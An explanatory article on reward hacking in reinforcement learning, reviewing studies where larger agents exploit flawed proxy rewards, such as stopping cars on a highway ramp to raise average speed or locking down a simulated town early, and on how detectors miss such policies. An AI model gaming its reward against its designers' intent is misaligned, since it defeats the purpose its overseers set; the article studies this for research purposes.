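# Phase transitions in proxy reward exploitation as agents become more capable

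## Proxy reward, true reward and agent capability

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. The score is usually a stand-in for what the designers want. Some agents do acceptably on a flawed stand-in until they reach a certain capability, then switch to a strategy that scores well but defeats the designers' purpose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine flawed rewards and reported that, on four of them, how well agents served the intended goal dropped sharply. It marked these drops only where the agent's neural network was made larger. The study used simulators of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and it is still the main evidence on the question.

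### Two rewards and a cleaning robot

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In these experiments, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

What training tries to raise is the return, a running total of reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

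J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, R is the reward function, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over many runs, since both the policy and the environment can be random. With this notation, we can evaluate the same policy under two different reward functions.

The true reward is the score that represents what the designer wants. The proxy reward is the imperfect substitute the agent trains on. Designers use proxies because the true reward is often too hard to write down. For a self-driving car, it would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and many other factors. In an experiment, researchers write both functions, so they can measure the gap between them, but outside the laboratory designers usually have only the proxy.

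Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the true reward, and a particular strategy for doing this is an exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a cleaning robot in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A clean attic is worth 1 to the family, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot's proxy reward is one point per clean room. If the robot cleans the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen, the proxy reward rises from 1 to 2 while the true reward falls from 3 to 2.5.

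Capability here means how wide a range of policies an agent can find and carry out. In the example, it can be varied by giving the robot a battery. If a charge lasts for only one room, the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one, because every room earns the same point. A charge for two rooms makes the bad trade possible. With a charge for three, the robot cleans the whole house, which is the best result by both the proxy and the true reward. More capability can therefore do harm, but it doesn't have to.

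Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank some two policies in opposite order. They prove that nearly all pairs are hackable. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one function is constant. The result is a strong warning about proxies in general, but it is little help in judging a particular proxy, because training may never find an exploit that exists.

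Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, relative to a base policy, which is a reference policy with ordinary behaviour. They first require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes proxies nobody would choose, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does, so a mediocre policy that still matches the base policy doesn't count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

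Pan and colleagues instead compared agents of different capability, all trained on the same proxy, with one another. The two comparisons can give different results. If a larger network drives fairly well and smaller ones drive excellently, the larger network has done worse than the smaller ones but may still do better than the base policy.

### Three kinds of flaw

Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into three kinds, based on how they can go wrong. Traffic examples illustrate each kind.

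The first is misweighting, in which the proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a city might want short commutes and gentle acceleration, which saves fuel, but use a proxy that includes both and penalizes acceleration too little.

A proxy has an ontological flaw when it uses a different quantity from the true reward to capture the same idea. For example, congestion could mean long commutes or low average speed. Laidlaw and colleagues found in a traffic simulator that, under a base policy modelled on human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. This relationship fails only under unusual behaviour, such as blocking an on-ramp so that the highway flows freely.

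A proxy with a scope flaw measures the right quantity, but over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The categories can overlap. Omitting a term is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so some omissions could fit under either of the first two headings. The labels are best read as a description of how a designer might make the mistake, rather than a theory of which mistakes are dangerous.

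### Training on one reward, scoring on the other

In every experiment, the researchers fix a simulator and a proxy reward, train an agent on the proxy alone, and score the resulting policy on both the proxy and the true reward. They then change the agent's capability, train again with the same simulator and reward functions, and compare the scores. If the proxy is good enough, both scores should rise as capability increases. The worrying result is a proxy reward that rises or holds steady while the true reward falls.

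Pan and colleagues varied capability in four ways:

- **Network size.** They changed the width of the networks (how many units each layer has) and their depth (how many layers there are). Between them these changed the parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator, so the largest network had somewhere between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.
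- **Training steps.** They let agents train for longer, and compared the scores along the way. This test used the Atari game.
- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulator they rounded the agent's chosen action to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. A larger step means coarser control, and so a less capable agent.
- **Observation fidelity.** In the pandemic simulator the agent learns about infections through test results. The researchers raised the share of the population that receives random tests, which gives the agent a more accurate picture of the outbreak.

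The four kinds of capability help the agent in different ways. A bigger network can represent more policies, and longer training gives the agent more chance to find a good one. Finer actions let it carry out policies that would work less well if its actions were rounded, and better observations let it respond to differences it could not otherwise detect. There is no strong reason to expect the true reward to respond to all four in the same way, and the reported results do differ. True reward declined in the tests of training time, action resolution and observation fidelity, but the study does not call any of those declines a phase transition.

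The network-size tests can't separate the effect of a more flexible policy from the effect of a more flexible estimate of future reward. All the training algorithms in the study are actor-critic methods, which use two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses that estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Pan and colleagues always made the two networks the same size, so both grow together. When the true reward drops at a certain size, the cause could be that the actor can now represent the exploit, or that the critic can now accurately estimate how much proxy reward the exploit brings.

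The algorithm depends on the simulator:

**PPO, for traffic and the pandemic.** *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes of improvement over that batch. Repeated passes over the same data tend to push a policy too far, so PPO clips the objective. Once the probability of an action has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value, moving it further in the same direction no longer increases the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with a clipping fraction of 20% and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty.

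The insulin task uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). SAC stores past experience and keeps learning from it, whereas PPO needs fresh data for each round. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which encourages the agent to explore widely before it settles on a strategy.

Pan and colleagues trained their Atari agents with TorchBeast, an implementation of IMPALA in the PyTorch programming library. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *TorchBeast*, found that it performs on a par with the original on Atari games. In IMPALA, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*, many worker processes play the game in parallel and a central learner updates the policy. The policy has usually changed by several updates by the time a batch of play reaches the learner, so a correction called V-trace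 reweights the old experience according to how likely the current policy is to take the same actions.

Comparisons between simulators are unreliable because the algorithm changes too. If insulin agents decline smoothly and traffic agents decline abruptly, the cause might be the reward or the difference between SAC and PPO. The main finding rests on comparisons between smaller and larger agents trained on the same proxy in the same simulator, which don't have this problem.

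### What counts as a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change like water freezing, where a small drop in temperature turns a liquid into a solid. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* applies the term only to "capability thresholds at which the agent's behavior qualitatively shifts" and the true reward drops sharply as a result.

Neither a change in behaviour nor a sharp fall in true reward is enough on its own to show a phase transition in proxy reward exploitation. Some changes in behaviour are improvements. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running animal, the Half-Cheetah, which took up cartwheeling under better optimization and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Its behaviour changed in kind, but its true reward did not fall. A sharp fall can also occur because training failed, since an agent that has learned nothing useful will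 score badly on the true reward without having found any exploit. Its proxy reward would probably be poor too, which is a reason to look at both curves.

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the patterns. Five agents of increasing network size are trained on the same proxy, and their proxy rewards rise steadily from the smallest agent to the largest.

| Pattern | True reward, smallest to largest agent | Behaviour |
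|---|---|---|
| Phase transition | 10, 12, 13, 4, 4 | The fourth agent does something that the third never did |
| Gradual decline | 13, 11, 9, 7, 5 | Each agent goes a little further in the same direction |
| Turning point only | 10, 12, 13, 13, 13 | Larger agents bring no further benefit and do no harm |

True reward can also peak and then decline gradually, as in the sequence 10, 12, 13, 12, 10, which peaks at the third agent. After the peak, further gains in proxy reward no longer benefit the designer, but the peak should not be called a phase transition because behaviour does not change in kind there. Some proxies also fail without a sharp change. Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the nine settings, but there are only four labelled transitions.

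Each number in a row of the table comes from a separate agent with its own training run. The drops that Pan and colleagues labelled are plotted against network size, so they are differences between finished agents. They don't show that any single agent behaved well early in training and badly later. People often picture reward hacking as something that sets in partway through training. Skalse and colleagues describe it that way, with both rewards rising at first and the true reward then collapsing as optimization continues, and they cite Pan and colleagues among their examples.

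Whether the true reward drops sharply or gradually matters in practice because developers often test small agents before they train large ones. If the decline is gradual, results from the small agents provide some warning. In the first row of the table they provide none, because the true reward is still rising at the third agent and extending the trend would predict a further rise at the fourth. Pan and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for monitoring the safety of machine-learning systems. Their definition doesn't specify how steep a drop must be or how different the behaviour must look, so applying the label takes some judgement about both the plotted scores and what the agents do.

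## Traffic control: four proxies and three sharp drops

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports four phase transitions, three of them in a simulator of highway traffic. In the best documented of the three, a car has to join the highway from an on-ramp. Smaller networks make the car merge, but larger ones stop it on the ramp and leave it there, because traffic on the highway moves faster when no cars join.

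### How the simulator moves the cars

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) is a traffic simulator that models every vehicle individually. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) describes a framework of the same name that connects SUMO to reinforcement learning. At each time step, Flow reads the traffic state from SUMO, gives the policy whatever part of it the researchers chose to reveal, and receives an acceleration for each car the policy controls. It converts the accelerations into speeds, sends these to SUMO and computes the reward.

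The policy controls only a few of the cars. The rest stand in for human drivers, and they follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, proposed it to reproduce jams that they had observed on German freeways. The formula sets a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

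with

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and s is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car in front. The 1 inside the bracket stands for the full acceleration a. The term (v/v₀)^δ grows as the car speeds up and cancels this acceleration when the car reaches v₀. The term (s\*/s)² makes the car brake when the gap s is small compared with the desired gap s\*.

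The desired gap is the distance s₀ that drivers leave in standing traffic, plus the distance the car covers in time T, plus an allowance for closing in on the car ahead. In that allowance, Δv is the car's speed minus the speed of the car ahead, and b is a comfortable braking rate. Wu and colleagues list typical values: a preferred speed of 30 m/s, a time T of 1 second, an acceleration a of 1 m/s², a braking rate b of 1.5 m/s², an exponent δ of 4 and a standing gap s₀ of 2 metres.

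With these values, the formula shows how hard a merging car makes the cars behind it brake. Suppose a highway car is driving at 12 m/s, 40 metres behind another car at the same speed. Its desired gap is only 14 metres, so it accelerates at about 0.85 m/s². Then a car from the ramp pulls in 20 metres ahead at 8 m/s. The desired gap jumps to about 34 metres, and the highway car brakes at about 1.85 m/s², which is harder than the comfortable rate. If the ramp car pulls in at only 4 m/s, the highway car brakes at about 6.1 m/s². The driver behind then has a slower car in front and must brake too.

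Even a smooth merge needs space on the road. At a steady 10 m/s, the formula gives a gap of about 12 metres, so an extra 5-metre car takes up about 17 metres of a dense lane and delays every car behind it by about 1.7 seconds.

Disturbances can also grow as they travel backwards through traffic. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 people drove around a 230-metre circular track. Part of the traffic came to a complete stop, although no ramp, traffic light or lane change caused it. Treiber and colleagues report that isolated stop-and-go waves on real freeways move backwards at about 15 km/h. A merging car can therefore slow down drivers who never come near the ramp.

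IDM drivers also wait indefinitely behind a stationary car. The formula avoids collisions and describes a single lane with no overtaking, so a simulated driver brakes, stops about 2 metres short of the car and stays there for as long as the simulation runs. On a real ramp, people would eventually try to drive around the obstacle or call someone to remove it.

For each car it controls, the policy observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind. It does not observe the rest of the road, although the reward can depend on the whole road. It outputs one acceleration for each controlled car.

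Pan and colleagues used two road networks. In the merge network, an on-ramp joins a straight highway. In the bottleneck network, a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The bottleneck network has one to four controlled cars driving among 10 to 20 human-driven ones.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, policies that drove only 5 to 10% of the vehicles raised average speed by at least 40% over all-human traffic. This large effect from a few cars is the reason for putting a learning agent into traffic, but it also means one car that drives badly can affect everyone.

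### Average speed in place of commute time

The goal in the traffic tasks is to keep commute times and accelerations low. In the main case, the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars.

Rewarding average speed is a natural choice. Wu and colleagues used a reward that combined the average speed of all vehicles with a penalty on acceleration, and it worked well on a circular track, where one controlled car among 22 learned to eliminate the stop-and-go waves. On a single-lane circle, however, a car that stops soon stops all the others, so a policy can't raise the average by holding one car back. A car that stops on an on-ramp holds up only the cars behind it on the ramp, so a policy there doesn't have the same constraint.

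Pan and colleagues found that smaller networks learned to merge the controlled cars onto the highway, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars so they never merged. The highway cars no longer had to make room, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars weren't getting anywhere.

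An invented example shows how average speed and average commute time can rise together. Twenty cars are on a 1,000-metre highway and one car is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 10 m/s. If it blocks the ramp, the highway cars drive at 12 m/s. The stuck car never completes its trip, so its commute is set at 600 seconds.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car blocks the ramp |
|---|---|---|
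| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 10 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed | 10 m/s | 11.4 m/s |
| Commute of each highway car | 100 s | 83 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 100 s | 600 s |
| Mean commute | 100 s | 108 s |

An agent trained on mean speed does better by blocking the ramp, and a designer who wants short commutes does worse.

How much faster must the highway become before blocking pays? Let n be the number of highway cars, v the speed of every car if the ramp car merges, and u the speed of the highway cars if it doesn't. Blocking gives a mean speed of nu/(n + 1), because the stopped car adds nothing to the total but still counts as one of the cars. This is higher than v when

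u/v > (n + 1)/n

With 20 highway cars the right-hand side is 1.05, so highway speed has to rise by just over 5%. With five cars it would have to rise by more than 20%, and with 100 cars by more than 1%. Treiber and colleagues cite measurements in which a traffic breakdown at a bottleneck typically reduced the road's capacity by about 20%. Capacity is measured in cars per hour, so this figure can't go straight into the formula, which uses speed, but it suggests that a 5% gain in speed from avoiding a breakdown is realistic.

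Cars that queue behind the blocker reduce the gain from the exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this in their version of the merge task, where a stopped car holds up others on the ramp. With m stuck cars, the condition becomes u/v > (n + m)/n. In the example, the highway speeds up by a factor of 1.2, so blocking still raises the average speed with three stuck cars but leaves it unchanged with four. The exploit works as long as the stuck cars counted in the average are few compared with the cars on the highway.

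The two measures diverge because a stopped car affects them differently. Its speed can't fall below zero, so it can lower the mean speed only by its own share, but its commute time has no upper limit. When all cars move at about the same speed, the measures agree, since a higher speed over the same distance means a shorter trip. They diverge when speeds are very unequal, which is what happens when a ramp is blocked.

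Counting the stuck car's commute as 600 seconds in the example is a choice that affects the result. Blocking raises the mean commute only if that car counts for more than about 433 seconds. If the simulation had ended after 300 seconds and counted the trip as that long, the mean commute would have fallen to about 94 seconds, and blocking would have looked like an improvement on both measures. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the true reward keeps falling as long as the cars on the ramp wait. The size of the drop in true reward therefore depends on the length of the simulation as well as the policy, so it is better to compare drops only between runs of equal length.

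#### Where the drop occurs

Describing the phase transitions in general, Pan and colleagues report a threshold in network size at which proxy reward rises and true reward drops, both rapidly. Because proxy reward rises, the larger networks probably didn't simply fail to train. The plots of true and proxy reward against parameter count mark the threshold with a dashed red line, but the text doesn't give the parameter count at the threshold or the scores on either side.

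The researchers also published a set of 23 policies trained to raise average speed on the merge network, for testing methods of detecting bad policies. One of the researchers compared the policies' true rewards, labelled seven policies problematic and 16 acceptable, and left ambiguous cases out of the set. The policy chosen as the trusted reference had a single hidden layer of four units, apart from any layers that preprocess its observations. A very small network is evidently enough for acceptable merging, and if there is only one threshold, it must lie above that size. Laidlaw and colleagues used four layers of 512 units when they reran the task with five seeds, and their cars also stopped on the ramp.

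Stopping requires a smaller network than merging does. A policy that always brakes can ignore its inputs and output a constant, and four units are more than enough for that, so even the small networks can represent it. The extra size may help the agent learn that stopping earns more proxy reward, or help the critic estimate how much more. It may also allow a more selective policy, such as stopping cars on the ramp while letting those on the highway continue. Pan and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

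The braking figures above suggest one obstacle to training a policy to stop. A car that merges slowly disrupts the highway more than one that merges quickly, so a policy that shifted gradually from merging to stopping could lose proxy reward before it gained any.

#### Was average speed a bad proxy from the start?

The failure would be less surprising if average speed had always been a poor guide to commute time. Pan and colleagues checked this by comparing the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy. For a given network size, they used one policy from the first 1% of training and one from the point where proxy reward was highest. Of the cases they tested, average speed on the merge network was the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward, and they report that reward hacking was most severe there.

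This is compatible with the positive correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues found for nearly the same pair of rewards. They measured the correlation across individual moments of human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues measured it across whole runs of policies during or after training. Someone who had only watched ordinary traffic would have good reason to trust average speed as a proxy.

Still, the negative correlation makes the blocked ramp an unusually favourable case for reward hacking. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking with positively correlated proxies, but the severity of the failure here is a poor guide to how severe it would be with a proxy that remains closely correlated with the true reward.

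#### How different the behaviour looks

Anyone watching the simulation could tell whether a car was merging or parked, but the difference is harder to see in the policies' individual actions. Pan and colleagues tried to detect problematic policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of the trusted reference policy. Every ten steps in runs of 270 steps, they compared what the two policies would do in the situation that the suspect policy had reached.

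Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. For policies trained on average speed in the merge network, a detector that averaged the differences over the whole run scored only 52.7%, while one based on the range of the differences scored 71.4%, possibly because only a few moments decide whether a car merges and a long average dilutes them.

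This is a phase transition because the cars end up in qualitatively different places. The actions that cause this can look normal on average, so a developer who monitored only typical accelerations could easily miss the change.

### The other three traffic proxies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* lists four traffic proxies in its summary. True reward fell for three of them as networks grew, and the paper classifies all three drops as phase transitions.

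| Proxy reward | Kind of flaw | Fall in true reward | Phase transition | New behaviour described in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes | Controlled cars stop on the ramp |
| Penalty on acceleration is too small | Misweighting | No | No | None |
| Penalty on lane changes is too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes | None |
| Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes | None |

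The last column is important because a sharp fall alone does not make a phase transition, and the study describes the change in behaviour only for average speed. It says that behaviour "typically" shifts at the transitions, so it may not have shifted in every case. For lane changes and speed near the merge, the study provides only the label and the plotted scores.

#### Too small a penalty on acceleration

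When the proxy charged too little for speeding up and slowing down, Pan and colleagues reported no fall in true reward as networks grew.

A wrong weight does harm only when the agent can find a policy that exploits it. In an invented example, one policy has an average commute of 100 seconds and 10 units of acceleration, and another has a commute of 95 seconds and 20 units. If the true reward subtracts one point per second and one per unit of acceleration, the smoother policy is better, with a penalty of 110 points against 115 for the faster one. If the proxy subtracts only 0.1 points per unit of acceleration, the penalties become 101 and 97, so the faster policy scores better.

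The ranking flips once the weight on acceleration drops below 0.5, because the faster policy saves 5 seconds but adds 10 units of acceleration. A weight of 0.6 would also be wrong, but it would still rank these two policies correctly. If the faster policy were also the smoother one, no positive weight could reverse the ranking.

Traffic often works in this last way. Stop-and-go waves lengthen trips and force drivers to brake and accelerate repeatedly. A policy that removes the waves improves both parts of the reward, so their relative weights matter little. The correlations support this explanation. Pan and colleagues report no reward hacking for highly correlated pairs of rewards, and the figure labels in the web version of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* suggest that the acceleration proxy was in one of these pairs.

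The paper gives neither the correct weight nor the reduced one, so it is hard to judge how demanding this test was. We would learn much more about the task from the lack of harm if the penalty had been close to zero than if it had been only slightly too low. Either way, the result covers one choice of weights and one range of network sizes.

#### Too small a penalty on lane changes

In this case the proxy penalizes lane changes too little, and the study reports a sharp drop in true reward. Its summary describes the traffic objective as short commutes and low accelerations, without mentioning lane changes. The true reward here presumably includes a larger penalty on them, since otherwise the proxy's penalty would not be too small.

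How the agents produced the drop is unclear. They can only set the acceleration of the controlled cars, so if these cars steer by the simulator's own rules, the agents can influence lane changes only indirectly. For instance, a slow car might lead the drivers behind it to change lanes. This could gain some speed while causing many lane changes, but the paper does not say whether anything like it happened.

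In the same simulator, too small a penalty on acceleration did no reported harm, but too small a penalty on lane changes was followed by a sharp drop. So we can't predict whether a more capable agent will exploit a wrong weight just from knowing that the weight is wrong. It depends on what the agent can gain by doing more of what the penalty was meant to discourage.

The published set of policies complicates this comparison. It includes one misweighted traffic proxy on the merge network and one on the bottleneck network, but neither is labelled with the penalty it involves. The lane-change penalty fits the bottleneck better because four lanes narrow to one there. Nine of the 12 labelled bottleneck policies were problematic, which is consistent with a drop in true reward. But if the bottleneck policies belong to the lane-change proxy, the merge policies probably belong to the acceleration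 proxy. Seven of the ten labelled merge policies were also problematic, even though the study reports no fall in true reward for the acceleration proxy.

The two could be compatible. The labels depend on how a policy's true reward compares with that of the others, so poor policies could be scattered across network sizes without true reward declining as networks get larger. The merge policies might also come from a variant that isn't one of the nine proxies. The text doesn't give enough detail to tell whether either explanation is right, so the "no" for acceleration is less certain.

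#### Speed measured only near the merge

This proxy counts speeds only near the merge, as if the road had speed sensors nowhere else. Pan and colleagues report a sharp drop in true reward.

Measuring locally can make blocking even more attractive than it is under a network-wide average. If the network-wide average includes 20 highway cars, they must speed up by more than 5% to make up for one parked car. Under a local average, a car parked outside the measured area isn't counted, so any speed-up is enough. If it parks inside the area with only four highway cars, they must speed up by more than 25%. An agent that can choose where to stop would therefore do best to park out of the sensors' range.

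An agent could also hold back highway traffic before it reaches the sensors. Suppose 12 cars all drive at 10 m/s, so the sensors record 10 m/s. If ten of them instead crawl at 2 m/s outside the measured area while two drive through it at 20 m/s, the recorded speed doubles, but the mean speed of all 12 cars halves to 5 m/s. This example is also invented, and the larger networks may have done something else.

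In the published set, nine of the 16 policies trained on this proxy were problematic. The trusted reference policy had two layers of 16 units, so networks of that size could still behave acceptably. As with the average speed proxy, the text doesn't give a parameter count for the threshold.

This proxy measures speed in too small an area, and the designers care about commute time, not speed. The sharp drop could therefore come from the same weakness as the blocked ramp, with the smaller area making that weakness easier to exploit. A proxy that measured commute time correctly but only for some of the cars would isolate the effect of the limited coverage, but none of the nine proxies does that for traffic.

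For the same reason, the three sharp drops in traffic are not fully independent findings. Two involve a proxy based on speed, and the best exploit for both may be to keep cars from merging. These two results show that the problem persists when the designer measures speed differently. The lane-change result adds more variety because it comes from a different term in the reward, but it is harder to interpret without a description of the behaviour.

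### Finer control over acceleration

Pan and colleagues also used the traffic simulator to test action resolution. They kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size ε.

With a step size of 1 m/s², for example, an acceleration of 0.4 m/s² is rounded to zero and one of 0.6 is rounded to 1, so the car can only hold its speed or change it by a noticeable amount. With a step size of 0.1, both accelerations stay the same. In the plot of this experiment, capability increases from right to left, as ε shrinks.

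Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. The written account gives no step sizes or scores, and it doesn't indicate whether the true reward fell suddenly or gradually over several step sizes. The result supports the broader claim that more capable agents can serve the designer less well, but the account doesn't label it a phase transition, so it can't be counted as a fourth sharp drop in traffic.

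This result also differs from the blocked ramp, where the larger networks gained proxy reward by giving up true reward. Here the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed nearly flat. Under a strict reading, that isn't reward hacking, which requires the proxy reward to rise. One explanation is that finer control makes possible many new policies that score about the same on the proxy. Training on the proxy doesn't favor the ones that are good for commuters, so it may produce a worse one by chance.

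Coarse control probably didn't make the ramp exploit impossible either. Stopping a car takes only crude braking, which rounding to fairly large steps still allows. If the agents with finer control did block the ramp more often, the difference would have to come from what the agents learned in training rather than from what the cars could physically do. The text does not name the proxy used in this test or describe how the cars drove, so the test may not have involved a ramp at all.

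Pan and colleagues motivate the experiment with a car that can correct its course every millisecond instead of every second. However, they varied the size of the corrections and don't report changing how often the agent acts. Faster reactions might matter more in merging traffic, where a driver has to fit into a moving gap, but the rounding test doesn't measure their effect.

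## Pandemic restrictions: ignoring political cost

The fourth drop that Pan and colleagues labelled a phase transition occurs in a simulated pandemic, where the agent acts as a government and decides how strictly to limit public life. The proxy reward accounts for health and the economy but ignores political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward was lower because it also includes political cost, and strict rules are likely to be unpopular when the public sees little illness.

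### How the virus spreads

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, introduced the simulator to look for better ways to reopen a community after a lockdown. The simulator tracks every person in a small town, normally 1,000 people, as they move each hour between homes, offices, schools, shops and other places and meet whoever is there.

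The disease follows a version of the SEIR model, named for the stages susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. An exposed person has caught the virus but can't yet pass it on. The simulator also separates infected people with symptoms from those without, and some of those with symptoms need hospital care or die.

A susceptible person's chance of catching the virus on a given day is

P = 1 − Π (1 − aₖ)

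The product runs over that day's contacts with infectious people, and aₖ measures how easily person k spreads the virus. The average aₖ is 0.03, so someone with five such contacts has about a 14% chance of catching the virus.

With the simulator's original settings, an exposed person becomes infectious after about 2.9 days, then spreads the virus without symptoms for about 2.3 days. People who need a hospital go there roughly six days after their symptoms begin, so hospital numbers reflect infections from about 11 days earlier. The outbreak is also partly hidden because 43% of infected people never develop symptoms. The 11-day delay is long compared with the outbreak. When Kompella and colleagues ran the simulator without restrictions, infections peaked around day 25 and everyone eventually caught the virus.

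Pan and colleagues say the population and infection dynamics are based on data from Austin, Texas. In the simulator's original settings, Austin's hospital records determine only how long patients take to recover or die, and the age distribution is that of the whole United States. Kompella and colleagues chose an average spread rate that made deaths peak after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden, and many of the contact rates were their best guesses. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic* (2025) lists the simulator among those whose developers did not validate them against the course of real epidemics. A rough model is good enough for studying whether agents exploit a proxy, but it is a poor basis for deciding how early a real city should lock down.

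### Five levels of restriction and one decision a day

The agent moves up and down five fixed levels of restrictions and can't set individual rules. Each level keeps or tightens the rules of the one below. The last column of the table shows the daily economic cost in the original reward.

| Level | What changes at this level | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rules | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay home, better hygiene, gatherings of at most 50 | 0.013 |
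| 2 | Masks, 30% fewer contacts, gatherings of at most 25, schools and hair salons close | 0.035 |
| 3 | 50% fewer contacts, no gatherings | 0.065 |
| 4 | 70% fewer contacts, offices and non-food shops close | 0.1 |

High-risk people face lower limits on gatherings at levels 1 and 2.

Each day, the agent raises or lowers the level by one, or keeps it the same. Going from no rules to a full lockdown therefore takes four days, during which the virus continues to spread. This is another reason to start early.

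The agent sees test results instead of true infection numbers. In the original settings, the tests given each day cover 2% of people without symptoms, 30% of people with symptoms and everyone in critical condition. If ten people carry the virus without symptoms, random testing finds one of them about every five days. The original agent also sees how many people are in hospital, but that number lags behind the outbreak.

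### What the rewards count

The original reward for each day is

r = −0.4 · max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 · (level/4)^1.5 − 0.02 · |change in level|

Here n is the number of people in critical condition and C is the hospital's capacity, which is 10 for a town of 1,000.

The first term is zero until the hospital is full. Ten critical patients add no penalty, but 12.5 would add as much as a day of full lockdown, and 20 as much as four days. The second term is the economic cost, and its exponent makes the top levels disproportionately expensive. The last term discourages the agent from changing the rules too often. Kompella and colleagues call the mapping from levels to costs arbitrary and say that real policymakers should replace it with actual economic costs.

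None of these terms measures political cost, which Pan and colleagues added to form their true reward and left out of the proxy. They describe the proxy in one experiment as a linear combination of the number of infections and the severity of social distancing, so they also seem to have changed how the reward measures health. Their paper gives neither the weights nor a formula for political cost, so the weights above illustrate how this kind of reward works but may differ from those in the study.

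### Why restricting early scores well

An invented example shows how an agent can have both less illness and fewer restrictions. Suppose infections grow by 25% a day without restrictions and shrink by 10% a day under level 4 restrictions. One agent locks down when 10 people are infected, and another waits until 80 are. For simplicity, both go straight to level 4 and stay there until fewer than one person is infected.

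| | Locks down at 10 infections | Locks down at 80 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number infected | 10 | 80 |
| Days in lockdown | 22 | 42 |
| Average level over 200 days | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Total economic cost | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The second agent gains about nine days of freedom at the start, but this leads to 20 extra days of lockdown. The first agent will score higher on any reward that counts only infections and restrictions, whatever their positive weights.

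The economic saving depends on ending the outbreak. If the virus kept returning, either agent would have to keep the town in lockdown about two-thirds of the time to hold infections steady, whether at 10 or at 80. Acting early would then reduce illness but not restrictions. Ending the outbreak is realistic in the simulator because the town is small and the original description mentions no infected people arriving from outside. Kompella and colleagues write that the ideal response is to stop all non-essential contact until the last infected person recovers, but that there is very little time in which this can be done cheaply.

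Pan and colleagues found that the larger network used this window better than the smaller one. They compared the highest level of restrictions each network imposed and how full intensive care was at that point. The larger network raised restrictions much sooner, while intensive care was still fairly empty. This kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average, which gave it a high proxy reward.

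Restrictions can be low on average and still be strict at a politically bad time. In the example, the first agent's restriction level averages only 0.44 over 200 days, but it shuts offices and schools when 1% of the town is infected and perhaps nobody is in hospital yet, so residents would see a lockdown without an epidemic. The true reward has a political term that penalizes this, but the proxy omits that term, so the agent has no reason to avoid locking down this early.

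### How large the drop is and where it falls

Pan and colleagues plotted this drop, like the traffic drops, without stating its size or the network size at which it occurs. Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents without the political term, and true reward fell to about −30, compared with −12 for the base policy. They used only one network size, so their result can't locate a threshold.

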